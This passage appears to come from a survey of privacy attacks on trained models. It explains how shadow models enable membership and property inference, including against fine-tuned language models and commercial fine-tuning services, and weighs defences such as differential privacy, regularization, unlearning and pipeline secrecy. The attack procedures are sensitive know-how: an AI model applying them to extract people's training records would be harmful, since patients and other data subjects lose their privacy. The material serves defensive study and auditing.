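| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

LiRA always did better than guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7. More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by 0.2%. The attacker knew the victim's architecture and training setup and had samples from the same pool of documents. Hayes and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what attacks that use less compute could achieve under these conditions.

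Training repeatedly on the same data made the models leak more. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-weight model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. For a 140-million-weight model, the AUC was 0.573 after the first of ten passes and 0.797 after the last. The first-pass figure was well below the roughly 0.68 for a model of the same size in the main experiment. They attribute that difference to the learning rate. So even when the reference models match the victim, the training settings affect how much the victim leaks.

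The most confident predictions weren't reliable either. In one attack, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring documents were members, compared with half of all the documents in the test.

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether that model would reproduce these members when prompted with their first 50 tokens. For the member that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens. A text-only attack that compares a hundred continuations with the original would miss documents like these, which LiRA can still identify with some success.

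Text-only attacks on closed models have nevertheless produced some high scores. Hallinan and colleagues' attack, tested on passages from books, had an AUC of 0.85 on two versions of GPT-3.5 and 0.93 on a third. But the presumed members were famous books, and the non-members were books published after 2023. Famous books are quoted widely online, so a model could continue a passage from one without having trained on the book itself.

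Their tests with Wikipedia suggest that such differences matter a great deal. When they compared articles written before 2017 with articles written after March 1, 2024, the AUC was 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. They then compared old and new versions of the same article summaries, so that members and non-members covered the same topics. The highest AUC fell to 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for GPT-4o.

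On this harder test, one version of GPT-3.5 scored 0.64. Hallinan and colleagues infer that newer models are more resistant, but on the easier test the newer models scored higher than GPT-3.5. OpenAI has not published its training data, so all of these tests rely on assumptions about which texts were in it.

### Shadow models from the victim's own fine-tuning service

None of these studies trained shadow models through a commercial fine-tuning service and used them against another customer's model. Hallinan and colleagues mention a partly similar attack, which requires the provider's permission to fine-tune a model. But that attack is meant to detect pre-training data, and the attacker fine-tunes the victim model itself.

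The closest evidence comes from models that researchers fine-tuned themselves. In the earlier study of transfer between language models, the attack also worked on unfamiliar models when the attacker had a copy of each victim from before fine-tuning. A customer of the same service effectively has that copy. If the attack works across different base models, it should work at least as well when the shadow models and the victim share a base model, provided the service returns the probabilities the attack needs.

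It is less clear that shadow models would improve on the base model as a reference. Ilić and colleagues tried several alternatives against GPT-2-XL:

| Reference model | AUC |
|---|---|
| The base model | 0.895 |
| The base model, fine-tuned on text that the victim generated | 0.891 |
| The base model, fine-tuned on unrelated encyclopedia articles | 0.864 |
| A smaller model | 0.789 |

The second of these most resembles a shadow model, since it has learned the style of the victim's data without training on the real documents. It did no better than the base model, which the attacker does not need to train. But it was a single model, scored with a formula designed for the base model, and LiRA might do better with several such models.

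On this evidence, an attacker would probably get more from shadow models by using them to set his threshold and to find out how much the service's method leaks. Testing this would require fine-tuning one victim and a few shadow models on a live service, each on a separate sample of the same text. At OpenAI, only existing customers could still run the test, and they have until January 6, 2027 to start the training.

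## Inferring properties of a whole training set

Shadow models can also reveal facts about a training set as a whole, which is called property inference or distribution inference. A rival might want to know what share of the clinic's patients are women, or how many have HIV, without caring whether Alice is one of them.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference attacks pose no significant privacy risk because they reveal nothing specific about any one person, though it allows an exception when all the data come from one person's phone. The owner of the data may still be harmed. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that conceals how many of its patients have a condition such as HIV, to avoid stigma. It is also hard to say what counts as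 a leak, because the purpose of a statistical model is to capture facts about a population, as *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) points out.

### Two groups of shadow models

Suppose the attacker wants to know whether women make up 50% or 20% of the clinic's training data.

1. He gathers records like the clinic's and draws many training sets from them, half with 50% women and half with 20%.
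2. He trains one shadow model on each set.
3. He describes each shadow model with a list of numbers, such as its internal weights or its answers to a fixed set of queries, and labels the list "50%" or "20%".
4. He trains another classifier, the meta-classifier, to tell the two kinds of list apart.
5. He describes the victim model in the same way and gives the result to the meta-classifier.

An attacker inferring a property of a whole training set usually needs dozens of shadow models, because each model supplies only one labelled example. In membership inference, each shadow model supplies thousands, one for each record.

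The method is older than the membership attack by Shokri and colleagues. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) trained speech recognizers with and without Indian-accented speakers, then trained a decision tree to tell the two groups of recognizers apart by their internal parameters. Its precision in detecting the Indian-accented group was 0.75, and 0.95 when they used only the five speech sounds that best separated the groups. Each recognizer contributed a separate example for every sound, so these figures measure classifications of single sounds, not whole recognizers.

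*Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (Ganju, 2018) also works from a model's parameters. One difficulty is that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's predictions. The attack therefore uses a description of the network that does not depend on the order of the neurons.

Neither attack works on a service that keeps the model on its own servers and returns only predictions. Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020), in *Dataset-Level Attribute Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, showed that predictions alone can be enough to infer properties of the training set. A single prediction reveals too little about the whole dataset, so they sent every model the same few hundred records and combined each model's predictions into one list. With 500 queries and three possible outcomes, the list has 1,500 numbers.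 They needed 100 shadow models, and logistic regression worked well enough as the meta-classifier.

Their attack could tell from a model that predicted length of stay whether a hospital had more female than male patients, although sex had almost no correlation with length of stay. It often worked even when they removed the sensitive attribute from the training data, because other attributes were correlated with it.

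### How much the predictions reveal

*Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) contains the most detailed tests of what the attacker needs to know. It uses census records, Texas hospital records, photographs of celebrities, X-rays of children's hands, and a network of citations between scientific papers. The property to infer was the average number of links per paper for the citation network, and the share of records with some attribute, such as being female, for the other datasets. The attacker's data came from the same source as the victim's but never overlapped with it.

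Their attack replaces the meta-classifier with a direct comparison of predictions. The attacker trains 50 shadow models for each candidate share and sends the same records to these models and the victim's model. He then pairs shadow models, one from each group, and checks which model's predictions are closer to the victim's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each comparison counts as one vote for a candidate share.

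For example, suppose the victim's model gives one patient probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 for two outcomes. A shadow model from the 50% group gives 0.72 and 0.28, a divergence of about 0.001. One from the 20% group gives 0.80 and 0.20, a divergence of about 0.026. The smaller divergence favours 50% for this patient, but the attack averages each shadow model's divergences over many patients before recording the pair's vote.

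On the census data, the attack could tell a training set with 50% women from one with 20% in 89.8% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. That sounds alarming, but such different populations are easy to tell apart. Suri and Evans therefore convert accuracy into the number of records that an attacker would have to draw directly from the training distribution to guess equally well:

n = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log(m),

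where ω is the attack's accuracy. To find m, divide the smaller share of women by the larger, do the same for men, and take the higher result. For shares of 50% and 20%, the ratios are 0.4 for women and 0.625 for men, so m is 0.625 and n is about 2.1. The attacker has learned about as much as he would by noting the sex of two random patients in the clinic's waiting room.

Some models leaked much more. In the same comparison for the X-ray data, the attack revealed about as much as 20 records would. The attack's accuracy, averaged over a range of candidate values, was also higher than that of the attack that reads a network's parameters on nine of the twelve combinations of task and property. Hiding customers' models may therefore do little to prevent property inference.

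The attack also worked when the victim returned only its predicted class. Suri and colleagues replaced the missing scores with 0.99 for the predicted class and 0.01 for the other. The attack's average accuracy fell from 82.5% to 77.3% on the census data and from 85.3% to 77.8% on the photographs.

### Shadow models of the wrong type

Suri and colleagues then varied the types of the victim and shadow models on the census data, again inferring the share of women. The table shows how often the attack correctly distinguished training sets with 50% women from those with another share, averaged over ten alternatives from 0% to 100%.

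| Victim | Random-forest shadows | Linear shadows | Two-layer network shadows | Three-layer network shadows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.1% | 78.9% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Linear model | 93.2% | 100.0% | 76.4% | 80.8% |
| Two-layer network | 69.7% | 56.6% | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| Three-layer network | 69.3% | 56.3% | 82.2% | 81.1% |

Suri and colleagues put the forest and the linear model in a low-capacity group and the two networks in a high-capacity one. When the victim and the shadows came from the same group, average accuracy was 86.9%, equivalent to 8.7 records. When they came from different groups, it was 72.7%, or 2.7 records. They conclude that using a different architecture does little harm to the attack if the models have similar capacity.

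The table supports this for the two networks, which were interchangeable, but less so for the forest, because both networks were better shadows for it than the linear model was. The loss from a mismatch also depends on which model is the shadow. Network shadows were fairly effective against a linear victim, but linear shadows were nearly useless against a network.

A mismatch also arises when the attacker builds shadow models on a public, pre-trained network and the victim trains from scratch. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.0% on the photographs, or from 3.2 records to 0.5. On the X-rays, it fell only from 96.7% to 91.2%.

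A mismatch can also make a defence look better than it is. Differentially private training adds noise to limit the influence of any one record. When Suri and colleagues trained the census victim models this way, the attack's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 69.3% with the weaker noise and 73.4% with the stronger. When they trained the shadow models with the same noise, accuracy rose to 86.4% and 91.5%, so most of the apparent protection had come from the difference between the two pipelines.

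The most effective defence found was to balance the sexes before training. On the census data, duplicating records cut the attack's accuracy to 51.9%, and discarding records cut it to 56.7%. But when the victim had discarded records, an attacker who did the same with his own data raised the accuracy back to 80.4%. Copying the defence did not help the attacker on the X-rays, however.

### Fine-tuned language models

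Huang and colleagues tried property inference on three open language models. They fine-tuned each one on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, with women making up 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients. In one version, the model learned to produce the whole conversation, and in the other it learned to produce only the doctor's replies, as the clinic's letter-drafting model would.

A model trained on whole conversations can generate new patient questions, so an attacker can estimate the share of women in the training set by generating some questions and counting how many have a woman as the patient. This attack needs no shadow models. For Llama-1, the average error at each of the three shares of women tested was between 1.7 and 3.3 percentage points. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar attack on models that generate graphs.

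When Llama-1 had learned only the replies, counting had an average error of 37 percentage points for a true share of women of 30%. Huang and colleagues did better with at least 35 shadow models, fine-tuned on data with between 20% and 80% women. They had each shadow model generate about 100,000 texts per prompt, recorded how often certain words appeared, and trained a meta-classifier to estimate the share of women from these frequencies. Its average errors were between 7 and 11 points.

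Building the shadow models on a different base model from the victim's, Llama-3 instead of Llama-1, made little difference when the victim had learned whole conversations. When it had learned only the replies, the error at true shares of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 points to about 20, which is no better than always answering 50%.

The words the attack selected suggest why. For Llama-1 models trained on whole conversations, they included "his", "her" and "female", which should indicate a patient's sex whichever model produces them. For Llama-3 models trained only on replies, they included "cigarette", "squats" and "nifedipine", a blood-pressure drug, all of which became rarer as the share of women rose. Such indirect clues varied between base models. An attacker who uses the same fine-tuning service as the victim can avoid this problem by choosing the same base model, if he knows which one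 the victim used.

A year later, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, tested a defence that trains the finished model further until half of the patients in its generated text are women, whatever the true share. For models trained on whole conversations, this raised the shadow attack's average error from 3.3 percentage points to 6.9 or 8.2, depending on the training method. The attack was still more accurate than always answering "50%", which would give an error of about 13 points. Given the results with differential privacy, an attacker might recover some of the lost accuracy by giving his shadow models the same extra training.

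### Whether a mismatch does less harm than in membership inference

No study appears to have run property inference and membership inference on the same mismatched models, so any comparison is rough. In the census table, property inference had an average accuracy of 89.7% with shadows of exactly the victim's type and 76.5% with other types, a loss of about a third of its advantage over guessing. In the CIFAR-10 results from Truex and colleagues, membership inference lost about half of its advantage against the three types of victim that leaked. Much of that loss came from naive Bayes, an especially poor shadow model, and without it the loss was 36%.

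Measured by average accuracy, property inference shows little sign of being more robust. Its worst loss on the census data was still smaller than the 93% loss that Pradhan and colleagues found for membership inference with the wrong image architecture. However, they measured success at a very low false-positive rate, and there is no comparable figure for the property attacks.

There is still reason to expect property inference to work despite some changes of decision rule. Membership inference depends on how the model responds to one record, and decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers respond very differently. The share of women affects thousands of records, and different models that learn the task well may pick up the same pattern. Suri and colleagues found that property inference on the photographs was effective after one pass through the training data and weakened once the model started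 to overfit, whereas membership inference generally benefits from overfitting.

The attacker can also combine many weak signals. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that noise in the evidence about individuals may average out over a large enough batch. Suppose that cutting the share of women in the training set from 50% to 20% lowers the clinic model's average confidence from 0.70 to 0.69. Its confidence for any one patient varies by about 0.1 for unrelated reasons, so one patient's score reveals almost nothing about that share. If the variations are independent, the average over 1,000 patients varies by only about 0.003, so the attacker can detect the 0.01 drop.

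Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every prediction in the same direction. Suppose the attacker's shadow models are of another type and always 0.02 more confident than the clinic's would be. His two groups then average 0.72 and 0.71. Whether the clinic's model averages 0.70 or 0.69, it is closer to the second group, so he concludes "20%" every time. This could be why linear shadows did so badly against networks, although Suri and colleagues didn't test it. Shadow models from the clinic's own service would probably share its model's general level of confidence if the service chose the same type of model for both.

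## Does keeping the training pipeline secret protect the data?

Keeping the training pipeline secret can stop shadow-model attacks when outsiders have no way to run it. Secrecy does much less for a public training service, because anyone can pay to run its pipeline.

### The case for secrecy

The best evidence that secrecy protects the data comes from the hyperparameter study. Pradhan and colleagues found that using shadow models with the wrong architecture reduced the attack's true-positive rate by nearly 93% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, a drop from finding 10% of members to finding 0.7% reduces the share of "in" verdicts that are correct from half to less than 7%.

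Unknown settings also make more work for the attacker. Finding them by matching outputs more than tripled the number of models the attacker had to train, and the method worked much less well when the number of training passes was also unknown.

Real attackers may also give up sooner than researchers do. Pavlovic (2011) observes in *Gaming security by obscurity* that cryptographers assume an attacker will find any algorithm that can break a system, and explores what changes if attackers have limited logical and programming powers. An employer with no machine-learning staff has such limits, but may not need much skill, because free software libraries already include membership inference attacks.

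Publishing a model's settings can leak information directly. If a service tunes the learning rate on the clinic's records, the value it picks depends on those records. Pradhan and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration that releasing tuned hyperparameters can compromise privacy. This is a reason to keep a customer's exact settings confidential, but not to hide the general method.

### What an attacker can do without being told

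The 93% loss comes from a test in which the attacker always used the wrong one of two networks, so it doesn't measure the loss from simply not knowing the architecture. An attacker who picked between the two at random would be right half the time, and one with a larger budget could train shadow models on both. Pradhan and colleagues didn't test whether matching outputs would reveal the right architecture, but Oh and colleagues could identify an image classifier's family about 90% of the time from 100 queries.

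Matching outputs did work for the learning rate and batch size. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that hiding hyperparameters gives no extra privacy to a model trained without differential privacy (explained below). Their experiments support this for those two hyperparameters when the attacker knows the architecture, knows which hyperparameters the victim tuned and over what range, and has many of the victim's training records. The experiments don't rule out a benefit to a company from keeping its whole pipeline in-house.

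An attacker who uses the same service as the victim may not need to reconstruct the training pipeline. Shokri and colleagues treat access to the service as a substitute for knowing the algorithm. So people who defend secrecy and those who dismiss it may be thinking of different victims.

| How the victim trained its model | What an outsider doesn't know | What he can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Public service with a fixed pipeline | How the pipeline works | Buy shadow models from the service |
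| Public service with adjustable or self-tuned settings | The victim's settings | Buy models with various settings and keep those that match the victim's outputs |
| In-house fine-tuning of a public model | Which public model, and the settings | Try the likely public models and match outputs |
| In-house pipeline built from scratch | Almost everything | Guess, or train models to imitate the victim's answers |

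Secrecy helps most in the last row, but even there its protection is limited. The attack in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* trains its shadow models on the victim's answers, and it was nearly as effective when their architecture differed from the victim's. An attacker can also skip shadow models and check whether the victim classifies a record correctly, which gives some evidence of whether the record was in the training data if the model is overfitted.

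### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have long objected to relying on a secret method. The usual source is Kerckhoffs's 1883 article *La cryptographie militaire*, which lists six requirements for a military cipher. Two of them are that the system must not require secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble, and that its users can change the key at will. Kerckhoffs therefore accepted that an army needs a secret key, but objected to depending on secret tables, codebooks or machines, because so many people would hold them that the enemy could capture one in any engagement.

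Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, but he was writing about a system that many army commanders would share indefinitely. He thought many ingenious methods would be good enough for a few people exchanging letters over a short time. A public training service is like the army's cipher because all its customers use the same pipeline. A pipeline that one company uses for one model is more like the exchange of letters, so his principle is a weaker argument against keeping that pipeline secret.

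Kerckhoffs also considered the argument that a cipher only has to slow the enemy down. Some experts were satisfied with a cipher that took three or four hours to break, because wartime orders soon go out of date. He replied that some messages matter for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every other message encrypted with the same key. Both replies apply to the clinic, because the fact that Alice was a cancer patient stays sensitive for years, and an attacker who works out a provider's pipeline can use that knowledge against its other customers.

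*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning. It covers adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model give wrong answers, but its conditions for an acceptable secret are useful here too. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system.

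A good secret is easy to replace and hard to discover, and a training pipeline meets neither condition well. If it leaks, the provider can change its method for future customers, but the clinic's model will still reflect the old pipeline until someone retrains it. Queries can also reveal settings and architecture. Carlini and colleagues give new random numbers generated for each answer as an example of a good secret. A fixed random vector added to every answer is a bad one, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the answer he expected from the one he received.

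A provider can follow the principle without publishing its methods. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding the design of a well-protected system can make it harder to attack. They object to relying mainly on secrecy, because this creates false confidence and tends to produce weaker systems over time. A provider that follows this advice would first make sure its models are safe from an attacker who can run the pipeline, and only then decide how much to publish.

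### NIST's current advice

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's current taxonomy of attacks and defences (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes shadow models as expensive and as needing many samples from the right population. It credits Shokri and colleagues with training thousands of shadow models, but they used no more than 100 per attack, so the expense is a weaker barrier than the taxonomy suggests.

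NIST does not list keeping the pipeline secret among its defences against membership inference. It comes closest when discussing model extraction, in which an attacker uses queries to work out a model's architecture or weights. NIST notes that preventing extraction can also prevent later attacks that depend on this knowledge, but warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around query limits and the detection of suspicious queries.

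To counter membership inference, NIST recommends differential privacy and tests that measure how much a model leaks in practice. It also cautions that many machine-learning defences are supported only by experiments and have no guarantee against new attacks.

### Changing the answers or the training

Shokri and colleagues tested four simple defences on two neural networks that they trained themselves, one on shopping records and one on records of hospital stays in Texas, each with 100 classes. Three of the defences altered the model's answers by rounding the probabilities, showing fewer classes, or using a higher "temperature" to spread the probability more evenly over the classes. The fourth was regularization, with λ again standing for its strength.

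| Defence | Purchases: model accuracy | Purchases: attack accuracy | Hospital: model accuracy | Hospital: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Show only the top three classes | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Show only the top class and its score | 66% | 89% | 55% | 82% |
| Round scores to one decimal place | 66% | 89% | 55% | 81% |
| Temperature of 20 | 66% | 84% | 55% | 76% |
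| Show only the top class, without a score | 66% | 66% | 55% | 73% |
| Regularization, λ = 0.001 | 72% | 77% | 56% | 66% |
| Strong regularization (λ = 0.01 and 0.005) | 63% | 53% | 35% | 52% |

Rounding the scores and showing fewer classes barely affected the attack, but removing the scores altogether cut its accuracy on the purchase data from 92% to 66%. Shokri and colleagues describe the attack as robust against these defences, which is fair for the first two.

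The remaining 66% is about what an attacker would get by guessing that a record is a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. If a model classifies all its training records correctly and 66% of new ones, this guess is right for every member and for 34% of non-members, or 67% overall. Shokri and colleagues suggest that their attack also used differences in how the model mislabels members and non-members, but those differences aren't needed to explain the result.

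Regularization reduces overfitting, which hiding the scores does not. On the purchase data, moderate regularization cut the attack's accuracy to 77% and made the model more accurate. On the hospital data, it protected better than removing the scores. Heavier regularization nearly stopped the attack on both datasets but made the hospital model almost useless. The 2026 tests of LiRA confirmed with a stricter measure that careful training weakens the attack.

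The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists more elaborate defences, including adding noise aimed at the records most at risk. Another defence, MIAShield, uses several models and excludes any trained on the record in the query. If the clinic divided its patients among five models, the four not trained on Alice's record would answer a query about her. The clinic could explain this method openly, but it would have to recognize her record for the method to work. An attacker might get around the defence by altering a few details, if the model trained on her record still responded to the altered version.

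A clinic could also attack its own model to find the patients whose records are most exposed, then try to remove those records' influence from the model. Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues tested three such unlearning methods on four datasets in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025). The results depended heavily on the method and the learning rate. SFTC made the removed records harder to detect but could make the remaining ones easier to detect. SCRUB had fewer side effects. The researchers recommend measuring the attack's success after every unlearning pass, because too many passes damage the model. An attacker who saved the model's answers from before the change could also compare them with the new ones and might learn whose records were removed.

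### Differential privacy

Differential privacy mathematically limits what an attacker can learn about any one record, even if he knows exactly how the model was trained. The usual way to train a neural network with it is to limit how much each record can change the weights at each step, then add random noise to the combined change. The provider can publish the amount of noise, as long as the particular random values stay secret.

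Two numbers, ε and δ, describe the strength of the guarantee. For any possible result, such as the attacker declaring Alice a member,

P(result with Alice's record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ,

and the same holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

This directly limits membership inference. When the result is a verdict of "in", the two probabilities are the true-positive rate, TPR, and the false-positive rate, FPR, so

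TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Applying the definition to verdicts of "out" gives another limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − FPR), and the attacker's true-positive rate can't exceed the lower of the two. The table shows the result for a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a δ of 0.00001.

| ε | Most members an attack can find | Highest precision if 1% of candidates are members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
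| 2 | 0.74% | 7% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 91% |

For ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.718, so the limit is 0.2718% plus 0.001%, or about 0.27%. For ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the first formula gives a limit above 100%. The second gives 99.97%, which is almost no guarantee.

In the earlier example, an attacker with the wrong architecture found 0.7% of members, close to the 0.74% limit that differential privacy would set at ε = 2. But he could improve his result by learning the right architecture. With differential privacy, the limit would hold even if he knew the architecture, every setting and all the other patients' records.

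A weak formal guarantee can still come with good protection in practice. Pradhan and colleagues attacked models trained with ε = 8, and no version of LiRA came close to the theoretical limit on attack success. They judged ε = 8 sufficient against both of their attacks that don't require the victim's settings. The limit has to cover the worst possible attack on the worst possible data, so it can be far above what any known attack achieves. But a clinic that chose ε = 8 would be relying on these experiments, and a better attack could change the result. NIST notes that the 2020 US census used an ε of 19.61, for which the theoretical limit is even weaker.

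Against these protected models, the attack that matched outputs did slightly worse than one that used the victim's real settings. But the noise had already defeated both attacks, so the clinic would gain little from keeping its settings secret.

The noise added for differential privacy usually makes the model less accurate. Pradhan and colleagues consider image models trained from scratch this way unsuitable for real use, and say that fine-tuning a model trained on public data works much better. The privacy guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, so this approach assumes that the public data contain nothing sensitive.

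A service that tunes itself uses the private records again in each trial. The simplest way to account for this reuse is to add up the ε of every trial, so 20 trials at ε = 1 give a total of 20. To test whether tuning leaks that much, Pradhan and colleagues compared models tuned on their own training data with models tuned on separate data. They found no statistically significant difference in how well the attacks worked, though they caution that a small difference could exist. They assumed that the owner kept the chosen settings private.

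Differential privacy protects individual records but not facts about the training set as a whole. NIST cites several studies in which differential privacy failed to prevent property inference. A rival might therefore still be able to estimate what share of the clinic's patients are women.

### What only the provider can do

A public service can't stop customers from running its pipeline, but it could make the pipeline less predictable, for example by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of passes at random for each job. An attacker's shadow models would then differ from one another, and from the victim, for reasons unrelated to membership. No published experiment appears to have tested this. The nearest evidence is that LiRA found only a quarter as many members when Pradhan and colleagues tuned each shadow model separately.

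The attacker could respond by buying more models and discarding those that don't behave like the victim's. If the service chose among ten equally likely combinations of settings, he would need about 1,280 models to get 128 that matched. He could no longer save money by finding the right settings once and reusing them. The added cost might deter an employer, but the clinic's model would leak as much as before, and some customers would get settings that suited their data badly. Differential privacy uses randomness better, because buying more shadow models doesn't remove the noise added to the victim's training.

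A provider could also look for customers who train many nearly identical models. If an attacker trains 128 models on random halves of one collection, any two training sets share about half their records, which is easy to notice. But an honest customer who tests a model on different splits of the data produces the same pattern. The attacker could also use several accounts or train fewer models. Salem and colleagues' attack reached a precision of 0.90 with a single shadow model bought from Google.

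Limiting queries to the victim would mainly hinder the attacker's preparation. Once he has his shadow models, he needs only one answer about Alice, but to match their outputs to the victim's, he must query the victim with many of his own records. Random settings and query limits might therefore work better together than separately, since random settings would force him to match outputs and query limits would make that harder. The limits would have to be strict, because a few hundred answers may be enough to estimate a mean and a standard deviation.

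### What secrecy costs customers and auditors

The details that help an attacker build shadow models also help an honest auditor measure how much a model leaks. Suppose an outside auditor doesn't know the clinic's architecture and guesses wrong. The attack finds 0.7% of members when it could have found 10%, and the auditor reports that the model is fairly safe. That report misleads the clinic and makes its patients no safer. Suri and colleagues' first test of differential privacy was misleading in the same way, because their shadow models lacked the noise used in the victim models.

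A customer of a public service can avoid some of this by buying shadow models from the provider, as the attacker does. The clinic also has the advantage of knowing which patients are in its data. NIST also describes tests that use canaries, artificial records that a tester adds to the training data and then tries to detect. Some versions need only one training run. These tests can show the clinic that its model leaks, but if the service hides its settings, the clinic may not be able to tell why or fix the problem. Shokri and colleagues wanted services to tell customers more about their models and about ways to reduce leakage.

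Secrecy can also hide a dishonest provider. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) describes malicious training algorithms that produce accurate models that perform normally on new data, yet let an outsider recover training data through ordinary queries. It advises customers to demand to see the training code and to understand what it does. A small clinic would need outside experts to do this, and some assurance that the provider runs the code it shows them.

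Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, mainly to stop competitors from copying their methods. Hall and colleagues reply that the security industry heard the same objection for years and became more open without apparent harm to the business. They also give an example of what outside scrutiny can achieve. Organisations once published "anonymized" records, including people's film-viewing histories, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Experts had expressed doubts, but practices changed only after researchers identified people in the published data, when it was too late to withdraw it. Differential privacy grew out of research on the same problem.

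Openness should have limits. Hall and colleagues point out that the design of ordinary software is mostly separate from private data, while a trained model contains traces of both. A provider can describe its algorithm, regularization and how it chooses settings without revealing anything about the clinic's patients. Publishing the clinic's model weights would be riskier, because outsiders could examine them for traces of the training records.

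The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure, mostly to regulators and business customers, but this does not give an attacker the settings of one customer's fine-tuning job. Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind fine-tuning services, and has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Providers must document the training process, including the main design choices, and give regulators this documentation on request. They must also tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the content used to train it.

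Article 53 doesn't cover an ordinary classifier trained on the clinic's patient records, because it is not a general-purpose model. If the classifier counts as a medical device, the Act's stricter documentation rules may apply once they take effect. For now, a clinic that wants to know how the service limits overfitting would probably have to ask for that information in its contract.
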